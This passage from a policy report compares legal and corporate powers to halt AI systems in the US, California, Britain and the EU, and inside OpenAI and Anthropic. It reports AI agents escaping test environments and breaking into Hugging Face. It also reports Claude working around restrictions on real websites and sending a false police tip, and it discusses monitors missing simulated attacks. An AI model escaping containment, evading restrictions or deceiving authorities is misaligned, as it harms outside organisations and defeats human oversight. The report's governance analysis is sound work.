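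The Georgetown briefing lists two other bills, one from Representative Tom Kean and the other S. 5417 in the Senate, among proposals to require kill switches. Feldgoise and colleagues note that only some of these proposals would also let officials order a shutdown. A bill that required only the capability would leave the decision with the developer. This would avoid political abuse by the government but would require trusting a company to stop its own product.

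Sanders and Casar's bill would give officials the least discretion over individual models. It would outlaw superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and temporarily pause advanced AI development. It would be harder for a commerce secretary to single out one company with such a ban than with a case-by-case order, although someone would still have to decide which systems met the definition. Developers could challenge the law in court, but showing that a particular system was safe would not end the ban on superintelligence. Congress would have to pass another law to lift it, and the president could veto that law.

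## Designs in California, Britain and the European Union

While Congress debates its bills, the European Commission already has the legal power to take a general-purpose AI model off the EU market. California's governor has proposed a power that could stop a model at the company that develops it, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in the state. The British government has rejected calls for a kill switch.

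### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

California's legislature passed a shutdown requirement in 2024, two years before Lieu and Moran introduced theirs. SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. It would have required their developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which meant ending the model's training and stopping every copy and modified version under the developer's control. The requirement excluded copies that other people had downloaded.

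The developer would have decided when to shut a model down. It would have had to write a safety protocol saying when it would do so, and to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that ran large computing clusters would also have had to be able to cut off customers training or running such models, so the developer would not have been the only one able to stop a model.

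No state official could have ordered a shutdown without first getting a court's agreement, which is also required for workplace shutdowns under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. The attorney general could have sued a developer for breaking the law, for example by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties, and asked a judge for an injunction.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. According to R Street's *California's AI contradiction*, he argued that regulation needs "empirical evidence and science" and complained that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions". He also warned that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Kaplan's figures support this warning, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 took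 fewer operations to train than the bill's threshold.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold and took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The office cannot order a developer to stop anything. Perez finds that state AI laws generally impose duties to report, assess or disclose but give nobody the power to interrupt a system. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

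### Newsom's return to the kill switch

Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that, after AI agents escaped from tests and attacked outside systems, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed. His executive order of September 18, 2026, sought faster oversight, independent safety audits and progress toward a kill switch. He also called for stricter federal regulation, according to Cirrone (2026) in *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*.

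The order told state agencies to speed up their work on two laws Newsom had just signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organizations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The order could not make companies build a switch, because a California governor can direct state agencies but cannot impose new duties on private firms without the legislature.

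He also asked four outside experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, to advise on shutdowns and other changes to the state's AI laws. According to *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026), they were to consider placing independent evaluators inside frontier AI companies and requiring the companies to develop an emergency shutoff.

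The recommendations that followed on November 18 went further because they would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). They would also require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, not just the largest, and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would restrict development inside a company even if no customer was using the model.

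| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who could stop a model under it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | The developer or a computing cluster, or a judge at the attorney general's request |
| SB 53 | In force | Nobody gains a new power |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed, with agencies preparing to apply them | Nobody gains a new power |
| Executive order of September 18 | Issued | Nobody gains a new power |
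| Recommendations of November 18 | Proposed | The state, in an emergency |

### Who would give California's order

The governor's summary of the recommendations gives the shutdown power to "the state" without naming an official. The Office of Emergency Services is a plausible candidate, since it advised on the recommendations and already receives incident reports. But the governor appoints its director, so its decisions about a halt would not be very independent of the governor's political interests.

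The summary also leaves "emergency" undefined. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* observes that the term calls for judgment, not measurement, so the official would have to decide under pressure what it means. The phrase "serious and immediate danger" in the federal SAFE AI Act has the same weakness.

Independent evaluators would supply much of the evidence, but the summary does not require them to agree that a model is dangerous before the state stops it. A law could require a registered evaluator to agree before a halt could last more than two or three days. The evaluators would need to choose what they examined because, as Bureau of AI points out, a review is external but not independent if the reviewer sees only what the company selects.

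Courts have no special role in the summary either. A developer could still ask a California court for a writ of mandate, an order requiring an official to follow the law, and for permission to keep running the model until the court rules. Judges might be reluctant to grant that permission if the official said lives were at risk, so the law should set a deadline for a ruling.

The California Emergency Services Act lets the legislature end a state of emergency by a majority vote in both chambers, without the governor's signature. Congress cannot easily copy this safeguard because of *Chadha*, which does not bind state legislatures. If a shutdown order depended on a proclaimed emergency, California legislators could end the order by ending the emergency, but they might not do so. Newsom's COVID-19 emergency lasted almost three years, from March 2020 to February 2023, and he ended it himself,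 so an expiry date would still be necessary.

Any such law will depend on Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation. Wolffe's *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (2026) reports that in early December Newsom was planning another order, which would let agencies start preparing for the new AI safety laws before they pass. The order could shorten the wait between passing a law and using it, but it would not let anyone halt a model before the legislature allows it.

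### What federal pre-emption would change

Congress could cancel California's plan by passing a federal law that overrides, or pre-empts, it. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Governor of California's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) says the order threatened to pre-empt state protections. But a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, and Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill.

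Newsroom America reports that Newsom asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as a minimum that states may exceed. The three main federal bills on frontier AI would leave stronger state laws in place. If one of them passed along with California's plan, either government could halt a model made in California, and the developer would have to satisfy both before restarting it. A president could not keep a favored company's dangerous model running, but a governor feuding with a developer or the president could switch off a product used around the world.

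If Congress fully pre-empted state law, only federal officials could order a halt. This would prevent a hostile governor from misusing the power, but states could no longer step in if a negligent president failed to act. Congress could instead let a state impose a halt of a few days, after which a federal court would decide whether to continue it.

Even without pre-emption, developers would argue that one state should not control a service used in all fifty. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the farms affected were in other states. A halt that cut off federal agencies would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because states may not directly regulate the federal government's operations. California would probably have to exempt those agencies, so they could keep using a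 model that nobody else could use. Davidson and colleagues' work on coups suggests why making that exemption permanent would be dangerous.

### The British amendment

In Britain, the Labour and Co-operative MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let the Secretary of State, a government minister, turn off data centers or AI systems that posed a "catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or human life. The government had introduced the bill in November 2025 to strengthen the defenses of essential services and their suppliers. TechRound reports that 11 MPs and ControlAI backed the amendment.

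This trigger concerns a risk, so the minister could act before anyone was hurt. It covers cyberattacks and hostile states as well as autonomous AI. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said the power would help if the government had reason to believe that someone was developing superintelligent AI on British soil. On that reading, the minister could stop a model during training, before its release.

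Sobel's proposal handles carrying out a shutdown and restarting afterward better than most of the US bills do. Data center operators would have to take part in emergency exercises and install equipment that lets them comply with a shutdown order. After an incident, they would need monitoring and other protective measures in place before resuming work. Exercises matter because a data center usually serves many customers. An operator that had never practiced might discover only during an emergency that switching off one AI company's machines also cut off a hospital.

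Operators would receive notice where possible and could challenge an order in the High Court. English judges can hear an urgent case within a day, but they normally review whether a minister acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether they themselves would have made the same decision. They also give ministers considerable leeway on national security. TechRound mentions no expiry date or parliamentary vote for an order, so if a judge deferred to the minister, the shutdown could continue indefinitely.

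The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September 2026, and Sobel's amendment has not become law. Hale (2026) reported the decision in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. The headline gives the main objection, which is that the systems would be "created in the US". If an AI system in Texas attacked British hospitals, a British minister could not switch it off, and closing data centers in London might disable the defenders' own tools.

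The objection is weaker for models that run in British data centers, whoever developed them. Miotti argues that a country that "can't pull the plug" on a threat within its own borders is not truly sovereign on AI. Both points are correct, and together they suggest a narrow power that covers only machines in Britain and is not guaranteed to protect the country from systems elsewhere. Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI monitoring company RAIDS AI, supports emergency powers as a last resort but says that once a system needs to be switched off entirely, "the warning signs have already been missed".

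The British government's own version of the bill would already let the technology secretary direct regulated companies, including large data centers, to take steps against threats to national security. Those steps might sometimes include disconnecting equipment, although the power is not designed for AI.

In a wider crisis, the British government could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to issue emergency regulations that prohibit specified activities, if it needs to act urgently and existing law may not be enough. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both chambers approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can issue new ones. The Brennan Center wants similar rules for US emergencies, and Sobel could have used the same deadlines in his amendment.

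### The layers of the EU's AI Act

The EU divides the power to stop AI among the people who use a system, national regulators and the European Commission, the EU's executive. A system here is a finished product, such as software that screens job applicants. A general-purpose model is the technology that many such products run on.

| Article | Who acts | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure |
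| 26 | The organization using the system | Suspend its own use and alert others |
| 79 and 80 | A national market surveillance authority | Order a fix, withdrawal or recall, and ban the system in its own country |
| 81 | The Commission | Extend a disputed national measure to the whole EU or have it lifted |
| 82 | A national authority | Require changes to a system that obeys the law but is still dangerous |
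| 93 | The Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model |

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure, to design them so that a person can halt them "in a safe state". At a water plant, that might mean handing control of the valves to a human operator, because freezing them in place could cause a flood. Perez criticizes such rules for rarely specifying what counts as safe, when the person should act or who is responsible if nobody does.

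Article 26 requires hospitals, banks and other users to suspend their use of a high-risk system when they have reason to think that it endangers people's health, safety or rights. The duties in both articles were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, for most systems until December 2027, and the European Parliament and the member states backed a delay.

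### From a national ban to an EU-wide one

If Spain's authority finds that a medical triage system breaks the AI Act and puts patients at risk, Article 79 requires it to give the company no more than 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. If the company does too little, Spain can provisionally ban the system on its own territory and must notify the Commission and the other member states. Article 80 covers a company that avoided the rules by wrongly classifying its system as low-risk.

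The other governments and the Commission then have three months to object. If none does, the law treats the ban as justified, and the other national authorities must take suitable measures too. If one objects, the Commission has six months from Spain's notification to decide, and the ban stays in force in the meantime. The Commission can then make every member state act against the system or require Spain to lift its ban.

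Each national regulator in the European Union acts for its own territory, as aviation regulators did with the 737 MAX, but the Commission can eventually impose one decision on all of them. If each of the 27 national authorities wrongly stopped a safe system 2 percent of the time, independently of the others, at least one would do so 42 percent of the time. But the mistake would usually cut off users in only one country, and the Commission could correct it before it spread. An authority that found a real danger could also stop the system only in its own country, and the system could keep running in the other 26 for months.

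If one company makes both the model and the product built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, the Commission's AI Office has the powers of a national authority over that product. The Commission is therefore often the main regulator of both the model and the product for the best-known AI assistants.

### The Commission's power over general-purpose models

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to use Article 93 of the EU AI Act to require a developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could owe up to $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the maximum daily penalty under the US AI Kill Switch Act.

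The Commission has good access to evidence. It can demand documents and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A scientific panel of outside specialists can send it a formal alert about a dangerous model. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, a threshold one-tenth of California's.

Oddly, though, Article 93 sets a vaguer condition for withdrawing a model, its harshest measure, than for reducing a risk. The Commission may order a company to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has produced a "serious and substantiated concern", but it may order a withdrawal whenever that is "necessary and appropriate". EU courts would also ask whether the withdrawal was proportionate.

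Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect. In urgent cases the Commission can act first, but then it must hear the developer as soon as possible and promptly review its decision. It must always give reasons, which Lutnick did not have to do in June.

Under Article 93, the Commission could make Anthropic withdraw a model from the European market, but the company could continue to run it in California and sell it elsewhere. Withdrawal would protect Europe poorly against a jailbreak, because an attacker in another country could still use the model against European targets. It would do even less about an agent that had escaped its developer's control.

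### Review by the EU courts

A developer has about two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, and can appeal the ruling to the Court of Justice on points of law. The decision stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court's president suspends it. The president can do so if the developer has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm, and if the interests favoring suspension outweigh those against it.

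The president can issue a temporary suspension within days, before the Commission has replied. But EU judges usually treat lost revenue as reparable because a company can later claim damages. A large developer might therefore have to show that it was permanently losing its place in the market. Challenges to national bans go to national courts, which can refer questions about the AI Act to the Court of Justice.

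### The reported investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI

The first test of these powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4, 2026, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. The Next Web reported that the Commission had asked both companies by mid-October how they contained and tested their models.

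Some lawyers told the press that the Commission may lack jurisdiction. The AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and the agents were still being tested when they escaped. The US AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap.

The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside the laboratory, so an accidental escape would not count. The exemption also applies only before a model's release, so a company could not rely on it when testing a model it already sold in Europe. The Commission could also point out that developers of the most capable models must protect them against security failures, and that under its 2025 guidelines a model's life cycle starts with its main training run.

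The lawyers' argument looks strong for an unreleased research model and weak for a model already on sale. An investigation would not halt anything by itself. But if the Commission lost on jurisdiction, it would have no clear authority over the stage at which some of the worst incidents have occurred, and the EU would need to amend the Act.

### Speed, politics and the number of holders

| Point | California's recommendations | Sobel's amendment | EU AI Act |
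|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate in an emergency | Immediate if there is no time for notice | Usually weeks, but faster if urgent |
| Who decides | A state authority, not yet named | One minister | The Commission for models, national authorities for most products |
| Distance from politics | Depends on the authority chosen | Little | Some |
| Who could undo a halt | State courts | The High Court | The EU courts, or national courts and the Commission for a national ban |
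| Where a halt takes effect | Potentially worldwide | Machines in Britain | The EU market |

Only the EU's arrangement does much to prevent a single politician from controlling the decision to halt an AI system. The AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, and a body with one member from each of the 27 countries makes the Commission's decisions. But the AI Office is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade with the United States. The Commission could soften a decision to avoid tariffs, or use the decision as leverage in trade talks.

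In the EU, giving more authorities the power to act does not always make a stop easier. Any national authority can remove a dangerous product from its own market, which works as an any-one rule within each country. For a general-purpose model, a worried national regulator mostly has to persuade the Commission, so Article 93 comes close to a single-holder rule. If a group of national authorities could suspend a model for a few days, they could act when the Commission hesitated, and the Commission could end the suspension if it disagreed.

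Of the three, only California could reliably stop the servers behind most leading US models, because its courts can compel the companies and executives located there. A mistake or abuse by the state would also have the widest effects. The governor's recommendations therefore need stronger safeguards than the AI Act has, but so far they contain fewer. California could adopt the EU's requirements to give reasons and promptly hear the company's side, along with Sobel's drills and conditions for restarting.

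## Shutdown decisions inside AI companies

A developer can usually stop its own models faster than a government can. It controls access to the servers, employs the engineers who know the system, and can act without a legal finding. In June Anthropic withdrew two models within hours. But engineers, the chief executive, a safety committee and the board may disagree about whether to stop a model, and somebody with access to the servers has to carry out the decision.

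### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had unusually strong formal powers in 2023. OpenAI was a charity that controlled a business, and the charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Their duty was to OpenAI's mission of developing AI that benefits humanity. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board.

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the announcement.

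Within three days of Altman's dismissal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, also signed. Many employees had money at stake, because investors had been about to buy staff shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Helen Toner, another of the four directors, reportedly told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

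Altman returned to OpenAI after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). An independent review later attributed his removal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, and found that the board had acted within its authority.

The 2023 crisis at OpenAI shows how hard it is to sustain a lawful decision that staff and investors oppose. It does not show that a board would fail to shut down a model, because nobody was trying to do that. A few engineers can take a model offline in minutes, whereas a new chief executive needs the cooperation of the whole company. Still, a board that kept OpenAI's main product off for a month would threaten the same people's shares and revenue. It might keep more of them on its side if it could show them test results, since the directors in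 2023 gave employees very little evidence.

### OpenAI's committee and the attorneys general

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 percent of the shares and can appoint and remove all of the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, oversee charities and could have sued to stop the change, which helped them obtain conditions on it.

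One condition, set out in a memorandum with California's attorney general, lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The attorneys general did not gain the power to halt models themselves, and would probably have to go to court if the committee neglected its duties.

At OpenAI, a group of safety leaders called the Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The board's Safety and Security Committee can object afterwards, so either the chief executive or the committee can hold a model back.

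The committee's independence is open to question because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that for such directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends the company's board meetings but cannot vote.

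Power over releases also doesn't cover models that a company never plans to release. The model behind most of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was an internal research prototype, so the committee would not have reviewed it for release.

### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic became a publicly traded company on November 19, 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with US securities regulators in October, describes how the company divides control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, holds a special share that lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another special share, introduced with the public offering, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters and on the other three directors.

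Anthropic's IPO filing states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Swiss version of a Wall Street Journal article, reported that the trust can stop company decisions, but the filing is better evidence. Trustees who wanted a model stopped would therefore have to persuade the directors, or replace them with people willing to overrule the chief executive, Dario Amodei.

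The directors chosen by Anthropic's trust might not have enough votes to order a shutdown. In late October, one of the four board seats the trust fills was vacant, which left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter in force earlier that month, the chief executive could break a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

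The public offering also came with a check on the trust. One of the four directors the trust picks is a "designated" director. If the trust picks a new designated director, or removes the current one without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* If the employees kept a designated director who sided with the three directors outside the trust's control, the trust would lose a shutdown vote four to three. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) similarly concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

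OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, but Anthropic's could achieve part of the same result by voting. Such a vote could help safety if the staff knew of a danger the trustees had missed. But many employees own shares and would lose money in a long shutdown.

The balance may shift toward the trust over time. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share disappears once the group that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. For now, it is unclear who would make the final decision about a dangerous model. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such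 questions.

### Who stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's on-call staff had to make the first decision about stopping, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The dates below come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call staff traced a security alert to a test of its models' hacking abilities and advised that they did not need to stop it |
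| July 5 to 7 | OpenAI took a compromised internal service offline, made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had detected and responded to an intrusion, without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| July 19 and 20 | A new alert led OpenAI to link its own agents to the attack, and it stopped the tests |
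| July 23 | OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work using that family of models, and locked away the weights |
| July 25 | OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the main model involved and models derived from it |
| July 29 | OpenAI found and shut down one more version from the same family |

Identifying the source of the attack took four days from Hugging Face's announcement and nine days from the first break-in. On July 17, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Three days later, the two companies compared stolen credentials and realized they were probably investigating the same attack.

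Hugging Face had full authority over its own systems, so it could cancel stolen credentials and shut the intruder out. But it had no authority over the models attacking it, which kept running elsewhere. On July 19, agents were still breaking into parts of OpenAI's own network. Even if Hugging Face had known where the attack came from, it could only have asked OpenAI to stop the models.

OpenAI had the authority to end the tests from the beginning. Its on-call staff saw some of the warning signs on June 27, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication with one another. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Pausing a test does much less harm than a break-in at another company, so the staff could have justified a pause even if they thought real danger unlikely.

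In late July, OpenAI took nine days after making the connection to find and stop the last known version, even though it controlled the machines and wanted the models off. An outside official ordering the same halt could not safely assume that the company knew where every copy was running.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds a reason to keep emergency halts narrow. The company detected and analyzed an intrusion largely with its own AI. If a government had responded by shutting down every advanced model, it might have disabled the company's defenses along with the attacker.

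### Automatic shutdown

On June 27, the test continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. OpenAI has since changed what its staff should do when they are unsure. AI monitors examine agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when a monitor finds something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If the paged teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

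OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page. In *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, Goryachev (2026) reports that OpenAI described its eventual goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" in a September letter to members of Congress. Goryachev notes that the 30-minute limit covers checking an alert, and that OpenAI has not published the total time from an alert to a stopped agent.

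Agents can do a lot of damage in half an hour. On July 11, they shared working credentials with one another 26 minutes after first extracting secrets from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in, leaving time for people to decide whether to shut the agents down, but a later attack might give less warning.

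The main drawback of automatic shutdown is false stops. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tasks a day and one in a million turns dangerous. Its monitor catches 80 percent of the dangerous tasks and wrongly flags one harmless task in 10,000. The company would have about ten false stops a day and one correct stop every 12 or 13 days, or 125 false stops for every correct one. Automatic shutdown would be worthwhile only if a correct stop prevented more than 125 times as much harm as a false one caused.

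Automatic shutdown fits internal experiments better than services that people depend on. Stopping an experiment by mistake wastes some computing time, which is a small loss compared with a real breach that could harm thousands of people. Mistakenly stopping a model that helps run a hospital might do too much harm to justify automatic shutdown. A company could limit the shutdown to the suspicious agent or the agent's network connection.

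An automatic shutdown switch also can't respond to dangers that its monitor misses. According to Axios, in tests that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. Better monitors may have since reduced those misses, but a company should not remove its human reviewers just because the switch is automatic.

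A developer that designs an automatic shutdown also decides how severe an incident must be to trigger it. If false alarms kept interrupting an expensive training run, managers could raise the threshold, and outsiders might never find out. Members of Congress have already had trouble getting information. In August, 31 of them sent OpenAI more than 23 questions about the Hugging Face incident. Representative Greg Casar called the company's unwillingness to provide the information they had requested "deeply concerning".

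An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by staging incidents to test whether the system stops. The company could also report every change to the threshold and every stop an employee overrides to a body that does not answer to the chief executive. A regulator could set a minimum trigger and let the company stop its agents sooner.

### Company policies on halting

Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies. Only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI, and none fully explained how to coordinate a stop or what evidence to preserve. Developers' safety frameworks have dealt mostly with whether to train or release a model, and much less with stopping one already in use.

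At least one developer has promised to halt a running model. Anthropic's 2024 policy committed it to withdraw a deployed model if the model became too capable for its safeguards and temporary measures could not reduce the risk enough. In February 2026, however, the company dropped its broader pledge to stop training when its safeguards fell short, arguing that a pause by one developer would achieve little if others continued.

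OpenAI's rules since the July incident are more specific about running systems. They set out when staff should pause an activity, and OpenAI plans to specify who may end the activity, isolate the systems involved and approve a restart. Naming who approves a restart would fill one of the gaps Perez found. But OpenAI wrote the 30-minute rule for its own research, and the rule sets no deadline for withdrawing a model from customers.

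Anthropic imposed a narrower halt on itself in October 2026, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It reported on October 9 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal use, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic suspended access even though it judged the impact minimal.

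Anthropic's suspension suited the danger because it cut the connection that let the tests affect outsiders and did not interrupt service to customers. It also shows that a developer will sometimes restrict its own work without being ordered to. But Anthropic decided what would trigger the suspension and how far it would go, and the owners of the affected websites had no formal say in either decision. In one July case, a Claude model had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

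Agreements between developers and the government have focused on the period before release. By August 2026 the White House had a framework for the voluntary testing that President Trump's June executive order called for. A person familiar with the White House briefing told Fortune (2026) that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk", two of the terms that determine which models qualify.

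The reported provisions cover testing before release and do not require companies to stop a model already in service. The full text might include such a requirement, but the White House decided not to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Even then, the requirement would bind only companies that had chosen to join, and their customers could not check whether they complied.

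In September Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating checkpoints as models become more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day. Perez observes that these plans address how fast companies develop AI but do not cover how to stop a system already running. The evaluators could still help with that. They might have questioned the June 27 decision, but they would need the right to take their concerns past the on-call staff to someone able to order a pause.

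## Whether an order could be carried out: incident records and the power supply

Someone with clear authority to stop an AI system still needs a person or company that can carry out the order. Records of past AI incidents suggest that this ability often existed when nobody had the authority to use it. For vehicles, robots and software agents that act on their own, the problem was usually a lack of technical means to stop them.

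### What stopped AI systems in past incidents

Perez examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He used 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. He settled their disagreements with rules he had set in advance and, in harder cases, his own judgment. He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

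In 972 of these incidents, or 80 percent, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as stopping it. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez still counts the system as not stopped.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of the 241 stops |
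|---|---|---|
| A private organization's decision | 76 | 32% |
| A government agency's order | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting it off | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

The technical cutoff, the closest thing to a kill switch, was the rarest response. More often an institution intervened, as when Uber suspended its self-driving tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, or when a Brazilian court halted face recognition in São Paulo's metro in 2022.

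The two models also judged whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, someone had a way to stop the system and did not use it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible, but either the legal authority or the technology was missing. Perez gives the example of COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Courts could have stopped using it at any time, but no institution had the job of suspending it when evidence of racial skew emerged.

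What was missing depended heavily on how independently the system acted.

| Kind of system | Incidents | Stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Produces output for a person to use | 883 | 18% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 23% | 34 | 25 |
| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 120 | 32% | 5 | 30 |

A new legal power would therefore have done little about most of the autonomous systems that nobody stopped. But of the 30 that lacked the technology, 15 were vehicles, eight were robots and only six were software agents, so the data are weak evidence about frontier AI. Only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that evaded or resisted a stop. In one of them, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer in 2022.

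### How far to trust the figures

Claude and Codex agreed on what had stopped a system in about 80 percent of incidents, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60 percent. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.46 on the first question and 0.32 on the second. Perez also checked 24 incidents on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and corrected the answer they shared in five.

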